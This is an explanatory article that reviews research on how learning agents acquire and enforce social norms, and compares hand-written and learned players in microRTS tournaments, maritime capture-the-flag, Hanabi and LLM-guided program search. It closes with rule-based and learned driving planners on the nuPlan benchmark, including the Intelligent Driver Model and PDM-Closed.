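The agents first stopped firing at unmarked players, which had made both sides lose points. Punishments of marked players then rose steeply as the agents learned to recognise, approach and hit them. The number of taboo berries eaten fell only after that, because an agent can't learn from punishment to avoid a berry until others have learned to punish. Punishments fell at the same time because there were fewer offenders left.

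This order explains how a silly rule can help. With two forbidden colours, agents break more rules early in training, which gives them more practice at punishing each other. Chasing and aiming are the same whichever rule the target broke, so practice on silly offences improves enforcement of the important rule. Compliance doesn't transfer, because agents must learn to avoid each colour separately. Later in training, agents with both rules ate fewer taboo berries in total than agents with only the important rule, although there were twice as many taboo berries to eat.

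The silly rule raised the group's total reward only temporarily. Koster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and compared 15 populations with the silly rule to 15 with only the important rule. The silly-rule populations earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), roughly 300 million to 600 million steps into training. Correcting for ten comparisons lowers the significance threshold to 0.05/10 = 0.005, which only the fourth and fifth periods meet.

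An earlier manuscript, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2021), gives the same test statistics but numbers the periods slightly differently. It also suggests that the advantage fades because agents must keep working to uphold a pointless rule and may avoid poison clumsily, for instance by moving more slowly in general.

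### Does practice really cause the improvement?

The comparison between conditions is a proper experiment, since the populations differ only in their taboos. It shows that the extra taboo helps for a while but does not by itself show that practice at punishing is the reason. Koster and colleagues therefore compared populations with the same rules. Among those with only the important rule, populations that punished more in the first 200 million steps spent much less time poisoned in the next 200 million (a correlation of −0.79). With the silly rule, the correlation was only −0.39, which could easily be chance (p = 0.15). The 2021 manuscript gives −0.5, which is also not significant. One possible explanation is that nearly all the silly-rule populations punished a great deal early on, leaving little variation to correlate with later poisoning.

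Agents that learn together all react to one another, so a correlation could have many causes. Koster and colleagues therefore also tested agents one at a time. They saved each agent at 20 points in training, switched off its learning and put it in a room containing only a berry or a marked player. They measured how soon it ate the berry or fired at the player, with a limit of 30 steps. Agents from silly-rule populations avoided the poisonous berry more and punished the marked player faster.

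These tests rule out the possibility that agents avoided poison only because a crowd happened to keep them away from it. Early punishing by the tested agents again went with later avoidance, with a correlation of −0.86 under the important rule and −0.46 under the silly rule, though the silly-rule correlation was again not significant (p = 0.085). The practice explanation fits all of this evidence, but its support within the silly-rule condition is fairly weak. A more direct test would give agents extra practice at punishing without adding a taboo.

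In both experiments, silly rules can help, but for different reasons. In the 2019 model, a silly rule helps agents judge how many others are willing to punish. In the foraging game, it gives them practice at punishing. The 2019 model could not have produced the second effect, because its agents need no skill to punish. The foraging result is therefore not a replication of the earlier one. It is a good argument for letting agents learn when the study is about how they acquire a skill. It is a weaker argument for using learning to build competent agents, because a designer who wanted reliable punishers could write the rule "fire at a marked player in range" instead.

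### The norm that the foraging agents did not learn

Koster and colleagues say that they specified the norm by hand and that the agents learned only to enforce and obey it. They compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" publicly declared what was unlawful but ordinary citizens had to enforce it. They add that they have not shown that punishment would evolve, since they gave agents a "hefty reward" for it.

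The 35-point reward for punishing a marked player matters as much as the classification. The group loses 20 points with each successful punishment, and no player would give up 20 of its own points to deter another from eating poison. Without the reward, a punisher would lose as many points for punishing a marked player as for punishing an innocent one. Koster and colleagues suggest that people in human groups might punish because others punish those who don't, but their simulation does not include this.

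### Learning what counts as an offence

Vinitsky and colleagues remove the fixed classification and let the group's pattern of punishment determine what becomes an offence. Each agent learns this pattern by training a classifier on the public record of sanctions, using a separate neural network from the one that chooses its actions. Most opportunities to punish pass without a shot, so the training batches sample shots and non-shots separately to keep non-shots from dominating the data. An agent that fires receives a bonus if the classifier predicts at least a 50% probability of punishment, and a deduction otherwise. An agent that doesn't fire receives neither. The classifier's output is also an input to the action network, so the agent can use it when choosing what to do.

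Suppose early in training, by chance, agents fire at red players slightly more often than at green ones. The classifiers learn this difference, the bonuses increase the reward for firing at red players, and the next batch of records shows a larger difference. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. It also makes the classifiers more accurate, partly because the agents change their behaviour to match the predictions.

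The experiments used two games in which a group does well only if most members do the same kind of work. In the first, 16 agents live among red, green and blue berries, and can replant any berry patch in another colour. Berries of a given colour grow faster when more patches have that colour, so everyone gains if the group settles on one. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. No agent gets extra points for blue. Each agent also has an incentive to eat rather than plant, and so to leave the planting to others.

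The second game has fewer agents and two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well only if the agents clean up one kind much more than the other, and cleaning both equally achieves nothing. In both games, an agent takes on the colour of whatever it last planted or cleaned up, and turns grey if it has been eating without working. An agent hit by the beam freezes for 25 steps. If it is hit again soon afterwards, it loses 10 points and is removed for a while.

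The baseline was the same learning algorithm without the classifier's bonuses and deductions. With them, groups in the berry game planted more than half of the patches in a single colour on average and earned more in total. Groups in the pollution game concentrated on one kind and also earned more. The number of punishing shots stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the gain came from a change in whom the agents punished.

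Nothing steered the groups towards a good norm, and the outcomes of the 20 runs in the berry game varied widely. Some groups settled on blue. The average agent gets 1 point for each berry it eats when all the berries are blue, a third less than the 1.5 it gets when all are red. A single agent can't easily change the norm once the others punish anyone who plants another colour. Vinitsky and colleagues regard such outcomes as realistic, since human norms can be harmful too, but an engineer who wants a particular result would have to add something to the design.

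### What the designers had to add

The agents still needed a lot of hand-written material. The classifier works from one image, so it can identify an offence only if the offence leaves a visible trace, which the designers provided by colouring the agents. At first, agents in a group that had already settled on one berry colour had little left to replant, so even hard-working ones turned grey when they ate and looked like idlers. The agents responded by rapidly recolouring berries to avoid looking idle. The designers then changed the simulator so that agents in a well-coordinated group turn grey less often.

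They also had to stop the classifiers from learning after 50 or 100 million steps, depending on the game. When a classifier kept learning in the pollution game, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They could not establish the cause but suggest two possibilities. One is that when a norm succeeds and nobody commits the offence, the records contain no examples of it, so the classifier stops identifying it as an offence and the behaviour returns. The other is that stray shots still hit cooperative agents, and the classifier learns from these hits to recommend punishing cooperative agents.

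Two further tests used the same game. In the first, agents that learned only from sanctions they saw themselves did better than the baseline but worse than agents with access to the public record. In the second, making the deduction equal to the bonus, instead of twice as large, reduced the reward slightly but left it above the baseline. Making every sanction public is easy in a simulator with 16 agents and harder in a large population, although each agent could train on a sample of the records.

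### Inferring rules from a list of candidates

A classifier of this kind stores what the group forbids across thousands of network weights, not as explicit rules, and needs a great deal of play to train. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) instead build agents that assume the group shares a set of rules that most members obey, without knowing which rules these are. Each agent watches whether the others comply, updates the probability of every candidate prohibition and obligation, and plans its actions accordingly.

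Bayes' rule explains why this can be fast. Suppose a candidate rule forbids picking fruit in a certain area. Agents pass up fruit there 95% of the time if the rule exists, and 30% of the time if it doesn't because they have other things to do. Each time an agent passes up the fruit, the odds in favour of the rule are multiplied by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. An observer that begins with a 1% belief in the rule reaches 76% after five such observations and 99% after eight. (These numbers are an illustration and do not come from the experiments.)

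Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than deep reinforcement learners do. Newcomers could learn the norms of an existing population by watching it, and groups whose members began with different beliefs converged on shared norms. These included rules for managing a common resource and for compensating agents who did work that benefited everyone. People can also read the norms the agents learn, such as "do not pick fruit here".

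The speed depends on what the designer supplies. An agent can't infer a rule that is missing from its list of candidates, and a complete list quickly gets long. If a rule's condition can require each of ten yes-or-no features to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible conditions for each action. With 20 features there are about 3.5 billion. The agent also needs a model of the game to plan, and it has to predict what others would do if the rule did not exist. The 30% in the example comes from that prediction.

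The amounts of experience are also not directly comparable. Agents in the foraging game spend part of their billion steps learning to see, move and aim, while the Bayesian agents start with equivalent abilities. Still, the contrast shows that inferring a norm need not take millions of steps if an agent already understands its world. This suggests a division of labour in which people specify the form that rules can take and agents learn which rules apply.

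### Conventions among simple learners and language models

Much of the earlier work on the emergence of norms used agents simple enough to store everything they learned in a small table. Vinitsky and colleagues describe two examples, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) and Sen and Airiau (2007), as treating norms as equilibria of repeated single-move games. In Shoham and Tennenholtz's *On the emergence of social conventions*, agents meet in random pairs and switch to whichever action has earned them the most so far. Shoham and Tennenholtz had asked five years earlier whether agents can reach a social law by trial and error, and in this paper they proved that, for some classes of games, the whole population eventually settles on one convention.

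They also studied how long this takes, which depends on the size of the population. At a minimum, each agent has to meet another at least once. If pairs meet at random, that takes about (n ln n)/2 meetings for n agents, or about 230 meetings for 100 agents and 3,450 for 1,000. The total grows only slightly faster than the population, and many pairs could meet at the same time, so size alone is not a major obstacle in a game this simple.

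Sen and Airiau, in *Emergence of Norms through Social Learning*, gave each agent a standard learning algorithm and had it play with a changing series of partners. They examined how factors such as population size and a mix of learning algorithms affected the emergence of a norm. A typical problem in this field is choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either side works as long as all the agents choose the same one.

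Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, used language models instead of tables, in populations of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents paired at random choose a name from a fixed list and earn points if they choose the same one. Each agent sees only the results of its own recent rounds. The populations nevertheless settled on a shared name. They often favoured some names over others even when the individual agents had shown no such preference before they interacted. A large enough minority that always used another name could overturn the convention.

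Unlike the agents in the foraging game, these agents learn without any change to their networks. Only the record of recent rounds in the prompt changes. They were also already trained extensively on human writing, which is full of conventions and advice about cooperation. Their success after a few rounds is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to learn such behaviour from scratch.

Both the early tables and the language models learned conventions rather than norms in the full sense, because no agent in these games penalises another for an offence. An agent that fails to match the others earns less, so no one needs a separate motive to enforce the convention. The foraging and planting games were harder because they involved punishment, which disadvantages the agent that punishes and so tempts each agent to leave it to others.

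### What happens as the number of agents grows

Few of these experiments are set up to show how learning changes with the number of players.

| Experiment | Agents in a group | Other sizes tested | What the main comparison changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | 100, meeting in pairs | None | The share of silly rules and the cost of signalling |
| Koster and colleagues | 8, drawn from 12 | 6 to 10, in the 2020 preprint only | Which berries are taboo |
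| Vinitsky and colleagues, berry game | 16 | None | Whether agents receive the classifier's bonuses |
| Ashery and colleagues | 24 to 200, meeting in pairs | Included in that range | The language model, the list of names and the minority |

The largest populations are in games where each agent's task is simplest. An agent that meets one partner at a time faces the same kind of decision in a group of 200 as in a group of 24. The same is roughly true when agents interact only with their neighbours. In *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, each agent occupies a square on a grid that wraps round at the edges, chooses one of three or four roles and can sanction only the eight agents around it. A larger grid adds agents without increasing the number each one deals with. Games in which agents move about freely and see each other as pixels tend to have far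 fewer agents. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* uses eight per episode, in a foraging game where players earn points by meeting others who have collected similar resources.

Among the experiments with punishment, only the 2020 preprint on the foraging game varied the group size, from six to ten players. Adding players did not make the results steadily better or worse. Going from six players to ten multiplies the number of joint actions by 7⁴ = 2,401, so the results should have worsened steadily if that growth determined how well the agents learn. But the range is narrow, and adding players changes several things at once. On a grid of 396 squares, the space per player falls from 66 squares with six players to about 40 with ten. Players then meet more offenders to practise on, have more company when they punish and get in each other's way more often. The main text of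 the 2022 journal version does not include this test, and Koster and colleagues say there that a population of 12 is too small to represent a human society. They assume that their results would carry over to larger populations but leave testing this to future work.

Vinitsky and colleagues and Koster and colleagues also compare learners only with other learners, not with hand-written agents. A designer who knew which berries were taboo could write a capable forager in a few lines of code. It would walk to the nearest permitted berry and fire at any marked player within range. Eight such agents would never eat poison, so they would have nobody to punish. Their advantage over learners would come entirely from knowing which colour to avoid.

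A fairer competitor would not be given the colours. It could keep a table with 24 entries, count how often punishment soon follows eating each type of berry, and avoid the types with high counts. People would write its rules for moving, aiming and counting, and only the 24 numbers would come from experience. Running it against the trained agents, in groups of eight and then of 80, would show how much of their billion steps went into learning the norm rather than learning to walk and shoot.

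## Tournaments between hand-written and learned game players

Tournaments put hand-written and learned players into the same game, unlike the foraging and planting experiments. Most use a round robin, in which every entrant plays every other. In the MicroRTS AI Competition, a regular contest in a small real-time strategy game, entrants get 1 point for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and the highest total wins.

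Such a total measures strength against that year's entrants, on the chosen maps and within the time limit. It doesn't measure the resources needed to write or train each player, and it poorly predicts performance on maps that nobody prepared for. The number of games can also mislead, because many hand-written players are deterministic. In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026) played 14 microRTS programs against each other and found that repeat games were often identical. For 191 of their 520 combinations of pairing and map, they counted all the repeats as one game.

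### Hand-written champions and a learner that knew one map

microRTS is a two-player game on a grid. Each side typically starts with a base and at least one worker. Workers gather resources and construct buildings, and a barracks produces light, heavy or ranged soldiers. In the contest, both players see the whole map, nothing is random, and a program has 100 milliseconds per step to choose actions for all its units.

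Hand-written programs won most of the early microRTS contests. CoacAI, which won in 2020, and Mayari, which won in 2021, both consist of Java rules for gathering, production and combat. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained a neural network for about 60 hours on one machine with a single GPU, using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Their best version won 91% of its games against 11 past contest entries and two simpler bots, playing on one 16 by 16 map and always starting from the top left. It relied on a hand-written mask that removes invalid actions. Goodfriend (2024), in *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS*, notes that an earlier version won 82% of its games with the mask and none without it.

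The skill did not carry over to other maps. Leenders and colleagues tested a published version of the network on two maps of the same size, with the bases in different places. It lost every game, even against a bot that moves mostly at random. The MicroRTS AI Competition's *General Rules* list both as public maps for 2025, so this network could not have competed seriously that year. The performance of hand-written programs also varied by map. CoacAI ranked sixth over the three maps together but tenth on one of them.

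### Training the 2023 winner

In 2023, Goodfriend's RAISocketAI became the first deep reinforcement learning program to win the contest. Goodfriend first trained it through self-play on the smaller maps. At first, most of the reward came from intermediate steps such as gathering resources and producing soldiers. Goodfriend then gradually shifted the reward to winning and losing.

After self-play training, the network won 91% of its games against the bots that Huang and colleagues had used, but only 20% against CoacAI. Goodfriend therefore trained it against the old champions directly. It played half of its parallel training games against CoacAI, and later against either CoacAI or Mayari. After three rounds of this training, it won about 90% of its games against each of them.

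The same network won less than 10% of its games on a 32 by 32 map that it had not trained on. Goodfriend further trained three copies of it, each on a different map, and each copy then won over 90% of its games on its map. The finished entry contained seven networks and chose between them according to the map and the speed of the computer. Training took 1.5 billion steps and 70 GPU-days.

The contest's rules favour this kind of preparation. Entrants play on 12 maps, but only the eight they know beforehand decide the winner. The table compares the contest with Goodfriend's own test, in which the opponents were four scripted bots, including CoacAI and Mayari.

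| Public map | Size | Win rate in Goodfriend's test | Win rate in the 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| basesWorkers8x8A | 8 × 8 | 99% | 66% |
| FourBasesWorkers8x8 | 8 × 8 | 100% | 95% |
| NoWhereToRun9x8 | 9 × 8 | 98% | 84% |
| basesWorkers16x16A | 16 × 16 | 97% | 100% |
| TwoBasesBarracks16x16 | 16 × 16 | 97% | 75% |
| DoubleGame24x24 | 24 × 24 | 98% | 80% |
| BWDistantResources32x32 | 32 × 32 | 94%, or 61% with a faster network | 54% |
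| BloodBath | 64 × 64 | 25% | 34% |

Slow computers may explain much of the drop on the small maps. The organisers ran the first map in five batches, in which RAISocketAI won 98%, 100%, 100%, 5% and 28% of its games. The program skips its turn whenever a decision takes more than 100 milliseconds, and Goodfriend suspects that some of the contest's machines ran slowly. Without the outlying batches, its average win rate over all the maps would have been 84% instead of 74%.

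Games on the largest map lasted about 3,500 steps in later tests, compared with about 925 on the next largest, so the reward for winning came much later. An early rush at the enemy works well on every map except this one, where building up an army first seems to work better. The network never learned to do that reliably, although 19 of the 70 GPU-days went to this map.

### Who was ahead in 2023?

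RAISocketAI won the title with a 72% win rate, the highest of the 11 submissions. But the organisers also entered six programs that were not eligible to win, and two of these did better. Mayari won 82% of its games, and 2L, which a computer search produced, won 76%.

RAISocketAI nevertheless beat both of them, winning 65% of its games against Mayari and 60% against 2L. Mayari and 2L finished above it because they did better against the other opponents. For example, when playing first against a simple script that rushes with light soldiers, Mayari won 88% of its games and RAISocketAI won 64%. Their ranking therefore depends on whether they are compared by direct games or by their average over all opponents.

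After using hand-written programs as training opponents, Goodfriend trained new networks to copy moves from games that Mayari played against itself, CoacAI and a third script. On the largest and hardest map, these networks won 40% of their games against Mayari and 20% against CoacAI, while RAISocketAI had won none against either. Further reinforcement learning raised their overall win rate from 71% to 88%, but lowered their win rates on that map to 5% against Mayari and 0% against CoacAI.

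### TMA and the 2026 ranking

A hand-written program, TMA, won in 2024. Leenders and colleagues describe it as a controller and four scripts, one each for rushing with workers, defending with workers, rushing with soldiers and defending with soldiers. At every step, the controller makes two yes-or-no decisions to pick a script, then sets a few numbers, such as how many workers should gather resources. It never searches ahead. TMA was the best submission on the public maps and on all the maps together, although the older programs Mayari and CoacAI, again entered as baselines, finished above it in one of the two rankings.

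Winning an annual title also depends on who enters that year, so Leenders and colleagues' own matches are a better way to compare winners from different years. They gave each program a strength score s so that the chance of program i beating program j is about 1/(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ)). A program that scores 1 higher than its opponent has about a 73% chance of winning.

| Program | Origin | Strength (95% interval) | Games won |
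|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI, 2023 winner | learned | 3.10 (2.77 to 3.56) | 91% |
| TMA, 2024 winner | hand-written | 2.59 (2.29 to 2.94) | 87% |
| Gym-μRTS network, on its own map only | learned | 2.30 (2.03 to 2.66) | 83% |
| ObiBotKenobi, 2023 runner-up | hand-written | 1.85 (1.67 to 2.08) | 79% |
| Mayari, 2021 winner | hand-written | 1.16 (0.94 to 1.41) | 68% |
| CoacAI, 2020 winner | hand-written | 0.69 (0.45 to 0.98) | 56% |

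The gap of 0.51 between the first two gives RAISocketAI about a 62% chance of beating TMA. But all three maps are 16 by 16, a size that suits RAISocketAI, and TMA scored higher on one of them. The ranking does not cover the large maps where RAISocketAI did badly in 2023.

A single scale also hides weaknesses against particular opponents. Leenders and colleagues trained a PPO network with TMA among its practice opponents, and it beat TMA in all 100 games. In 99 of them, its workers destroyed TMA's barracks and then its base by step 425, and the 100 games contained only six different sequences of play. Much the same style of play lost 98 of 100 games to RAISocketAI. The network had learned to exploit a weakness in one fixed opponent, much as Littman's specially trained challengers did in the soccer game.

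The main system is a hybrid. People wrote 16 commands, such as "grow" for the economy or "heavy" for the army, each with a test of success, and a network was trained to carry them out. The hybrid won 34% of its decisive games against RAISocketAI, an opponent it had never met in training, while the network trained without commands won 1%. Each figure comes from a single training run and a single map. Some of the hand-written tests were poor measures of success. The "offence" command passed its test 79% of the time in training, but issuing it mid-game did not move the army forward.

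### One player with many units

microRTS has only two players, however many units are on the board. Each extra unit multiplies the possible combinations of actions, just as an extra player would. But one program controls all of a side's units, has access to all their observations and pursues a single goal, so it doesn't have to infer what a teammate knows or adjust while a teammate learns.

The networks in these contests avoid the exponential growth by giving each square of the map its own action probabilities. In Huang and colleagues' version, 78 numbers per square cover the type of action, its direction and its target, so a 16 by 16 map needs 19,968 outputs however many units the player has. The drawback is that the network picks each unit's action independently of the other units' actions in that step.

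The best evidence for learning in games of this kind comes from StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game far more complex than microRTS. Huang and colleagues write that most earlier bots played the full game poorly against people, until DeepMind's AlphaStar defeated professionals. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then trained for 44 days on 3,072 cores of specialised chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores. Hand-written programs have done better against learned programs trained with less computing power. Goodfriend lists four strategy contests held on the competition website Kaggle since 2020. Rule-based programs won three of them (Halite, Kore and the second season of Lux AI), and a deep reinforcement learning program won the first season of Lux AI.

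### Capture the flag with four boats

*Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (Beason, Novitzky and colleagues, 2024) describes two weeks of games played on the water in autumn 2023. Each team had two uncrewed boats, and each boat had to choose its own actions. A team earned 1 point for grabbing the other side's flag and 2 more for bringing it home. A boat could tag an intruder on its own side of the field, and the tagged boat then had to return to base before rejoining play.

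The rule-based entries started from a crude default in which one boat headed straight for the enemy flag and the other circled its own. One team improved on this in three stages during the first few days. It first switched on a ready-made behaviour that made the defender chase intruders, then made the attacker avoid defenders. In the last version, both boats attack until an enemy enters their zone, then both return to tag it. The team wrote no new code, only settings for existing software, and the last rule works unchanged for any number of boats.

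Another rule-based entry classified its opponent by its behavior. If the opponent did not cross the midfield line within about two minutes, the program treated it as a defender. When attackers swerved to avoid being tagged, the program tried to force them out of bounds, where the safety software slowed them down. The designers adapted the program from a one-against-one player by assigning each boat one opponent and having it ignore its teammate. Unlike the rule that sends both boats home, this assignment rule has no obvious extension to teams of unequal size.

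The teams that used learning trained their policies in Pyquaticus, a fast simulator with matching game rules and boat dynamics, then ran them on the real boats. The rule-based teams did better. Beason and colleagues limit this finding to the methods "as implemented in these competitions", and their discussion is mostly qualitative. They call for closer integration between the simulator and the boats' control software, better-designed rewards and more work on the transfer from simulation to reality. They expect the gap to narrow as learning methods develop.

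With only four boats, the contest is weak evidence about games with many players. It does show that people can revise rules on the spot with little effort, while a learned policy has to be retrained in a simulator that may not match conditions on the water. Both kinds of entry also had to run the same two hand-written safety behaviours, one to avoid collisions and one to return stray boats to the field.

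### Where more players help a written rule

More players don't necessarily weaken a hand-written convention. Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players who see everyone's cards except their own. A player can spend a scarce hint token to point out all the cards of one colour or one number in a teammate's hand. With five players, each player has four teammates and two types of hint, so they can always choose among eight kinds of hint.

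A designer can use these eight hints as a code that advises all four teammates at once. Each player holds four cards, and the designer numbers the eight simple pieces of advice, "play" or "discard" for each card, from 0 to 7. All the players know the rule that determines the best advice for any visible hand. The player giving the hint adds up the four teammates' numbers and signals the remainder after division by 8. If the numbers are 3, 5, 0 and 6, the total is 14 and the remainder is 6. The teammate whose number is 5 can see the other three hands, whose numbers add up to 9, and works out that only 5 gives a remainder of 6.

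The same trick conveys far less with two players, because there is only one teammate and two kinds of hint. Adding players makes the rule more powerful but hardly any longer to write down. A learner would find it hard to discover the code in small steps, because it is useless until the other players can decode it. The convention also requires everybody to know it and want to follow it. In Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and may break their promises, rivals have no reason to adopt a rule just because it would suit somebody else.

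### Programs that a machine writes

The program 2L in the 2023 contest was rule-based, but a search algorithm generated its rules. Moraes, Aleixo and colleagues (2023) developed the method, also called 2L, in *Choosing Well Your Opponents*. People first define a small programming language for the game, with conditions and commands. The search then starts with an arbitrary program, replaces a random part with newly generated code, and keeps the change if the program does better against a set of opponents.

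The programs a search finds depend heavily on the opponents it trains against. Consider a game in which rangers choose which gates of a park to defend, and poachers win if they attack any undefended gate. With two gates, a search that always trains against only the latest opponent can cycle. Rangers who defend only gate 2 lose to poachers who attack gate 1, so the rangers switch to gate 1, the poachers switch to gate 2, and the rangers return to gate 2. If the search keeps both attacks as opponents, only a program that defends both gates beats them. Keeping every past opponent is slow, so 2L drops those that add no information.

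The choice of language also affects the length of a program for this game. Moraes and colleagues use a language in which a perfect defence of n gates needs n separate instructions, which makes it hard to find when n is large. The same defence would take one line in a language with a command for "every gate".

In a simulated microRTS tournament, 2L had the highest average win rate, ahead of the hand-written winners of the two latest contests. The results of its games against RAISocketAI in 2023 depended heavily on map size. RAISocketAI won every game on basesWorkers16x16A, 3% of games on the 32 by 32 map, and none on the 64 by 64 map.

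Moraes, Sadmine and colleagues (2025), in *InnateCoder*, give this kind of search a better starting point with the help of a language model:

1. The model receives a description of the game and the grammar of the programming language, and writes a set of complete programs. These seldom play well.
2. The system cuts each program into fragments. For example, "if b then c₁ c₂" yields the whole rule, the condition b, the commands c₁ and c₂, and the pair c₁ c₂.
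3. It runs the fragments that can issue actions in several hundred game states and records what each one does. If several fragments behave identically, it keeps one.
4. The search changes one part of a candidate program at a time. With a probability of 60% it inserts a stored fragment, and otherwise it inserts random code, so that it can still reach every program in the language.

The third step saves work because programs with different text often behave the same way, and a search that ignores this keeps testing the same player. On four microRTS maps, from 9 by 8 to 64 by 64, the system needed fewer games to find good programs than versions without fragments or with fragments learned from play. Moraes and colleagues report that the system's programs match and often beat those produced by the best existing methods. They call the system inexpensive because it queries the language model only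 a few times, before the search starts. Leenders and colleagues describe the results as competitive with past contest winners.

A person can read and edit the rules in these programs, but the programs are not hand-specified, because a search selected the rules by playing the game. In that respect the search resembles training, but it changes lines of code instead of numerical weights. People still supply the programming language, which in microRTS includes specialised functions for the game. The language determines which strategies can be written as programs short enough for the search to find.

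Newer systems have language models rewrite whole programs over many rounds and keep the ones that play best. In Planet Wars, a strategy game about capturing planets, however, human ingenuity and reinforcement learning have produced the best results so far, according to Lucas (2026) in *Planet Wars AI @ IEEE WCCI 2026*. He reports that TeamTitansV3, which combines heuristics with a simulator to look ahead, won the contest at the AAMAS conference in 2026. The best placing he cites for a program designed with a language model is third, for Galactic Armada in September 2025.

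The ranking in planet-wars-rts' *IEEE CoG 2025 Results*, where Galactic Armada came third, is based on games with randomly drawn settings, such as the number of planets and how fast they grow. This tests general play better than a fixed list of maps. In another contest that year, reported in *GECCO 2025 Results*, TeamTitansV3 won 99.0% of its 1,200 games and the runner-up won 62.7%, so the field may have been weak.

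The 2026 MicroRTS LLM Competition tests language models against six reference bots on 8 by 8 and 16 by 16 maps. The bots include CoacAI but none of the five programs ranked above it in Leenders and colleagues' table.

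## Road traffic: rule-based and learned driving planners compared

Road traffic is a game with many players, who follow written norms, such as speed limits, and unwritten ones. In Pittsburgh, for example, local custom affects who goes first when a car turns left. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) records that custom, along with double parking in Boston and crowded casino pick-up zones in Las Vegas.

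The nuPlan benchmark draws on 1,282 hours of human driving in four cities. It tests planners, the software that chooses a car's path and speed after other software has located the surrounding objects. Every planner starts from the same recorded scenes, whereas the results of a game tournament depend on who enters. nuPlan also supplies a detailed map and accurate positions for everything nearby, so perception errors hardly affect the scores.

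### Predicting a drive and performing one

In an open-loop test, the recording plays unchanged and the planner only proposes a path for the next eight seconds. The score depends on how close that path is to the human driver's. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car for 15 seconds, so if the car drifts half a metre to the left, the planner has to continue from there. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements, even when the tested car is in the way, or use a simple driver model to react to it. Pedestrians and cyclists always follow their recorded movements.

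The closed-loop score, from 0 to 100, is a weighted average of four subscores, multiplied by several penalty factors. The weights are 5 for staying well clear of a collision, 5 for progress, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A planner that gets 60% for progress and full marks for everything else scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2)/16 = 87.5%. If it causes a crash with another vehicle or leaves the road, it scores 0. The score directly includes the speed limit and the direction of traffic, but not a custom like Pittsburgh's. Other drivers also cannot punish the tested car.

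### A formula for following the car ahead

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) in 2000 to simulate traffic. It sets a car's acceleration along its lane:

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap closes. The desired gap s\* combines a minimum distance s₀, a time headway T and an allowance for closing speed. The designer also chooses the maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b and the exponent δ, which determines how sharply acceleration falls as the car nears its target speed.

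Suppose a car with a target speed of 15 m/s is following another, and both are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h). *LLM-ASSIST* (Sharan, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2024) gives 1 m and 1.5 seconds as the default minimum distance and headway of a planner built on IDM. The desired gap is then 1 + 10 × 1.5 = 16 m. With illustrative values of a = 1.5 m/s², b = 3 m/s² and δ = 4, the following car accelerates at 0.8 m/s² if the actual gap is 32 m and brakes at 4.8 m/s² if it is 8 m. The gap settles at about 18 m. If the car ahead were 5 m/s slower, the desired gap would be about 28 m, and a car 32 m behind would barely accelerate.

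The IDM formula calculates a car's acceleration from only the car's own speed, the gap and the closing speed. Its designers did not have to list any scenarios, yet it gives an acceleration in all of them, even though 20 nearby vehicles with 100 possible positions each would have 10⁴⁰ arrangements. Sharan and colleagues argue that rule-based planners do not scale because nobody can enumerate all possible driving scenarios, but that objection applies to a lookup table rather than to IDM. A more serious weakness is that the formula sometimes gives a bad answer. For example, a car that follows IDM stops behind a parked lorry and waits for as long as the lorry stays there.

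### Choosing among fifteen candidates

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, extended IDM into a planner called PDM-Closed. They had found that any single target speed made IDM too aggressive in some scenes and too slow in others. PDM-Closed first searches the map for a route and takes the centre line of its lanes. It then repeats five steps throughout the drive:

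1. It forecasts where every vehicle and pedestrian will be over the next eight seconds, assuming that each keeps its current speed and direction.
2. It runs IDM with target speeds of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the speed limit, both along the centre line and 1 m to either side. This gives 5 × 3 = 15 candidate trajectories, each four seconds long.
3. It simulates how the car would actually move if it attempted each candidate.
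4. It scores the results for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort.
5. It follows the best candidate, or makes an emergency stop if even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds.

The simulation lets a few rules handle combinations of events that no rule describes. PDM-Closed has no rule for a cyclist drifting into the lane while a van brakes ahead, but it forecasts the motion of both, lowers the score of any candidate trajectory that would hit either, and picks the best of the others.

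The planner's score in reactive traffic fell from 92 to 89 without the sideways offsets, to 88 without the range of target speeds, and to 86 without the forecasts. When Sharan and colleagues increased the number of candidates to 8,505 at each step, the score in replayed traffic fell from 92.5 to 77.8. They suspect that the constant-speed forecasts are too crude for picking the best of so many.

### Different winners in the two tests

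Dauner and colleagues compared planners on Val14, a set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios.

| Planner | Origin | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | learned by imitation | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP | learned by imitation | 83 | 59 | 55 |
| PlanCNN | learned by imitation | 64 | 73 | 72 |
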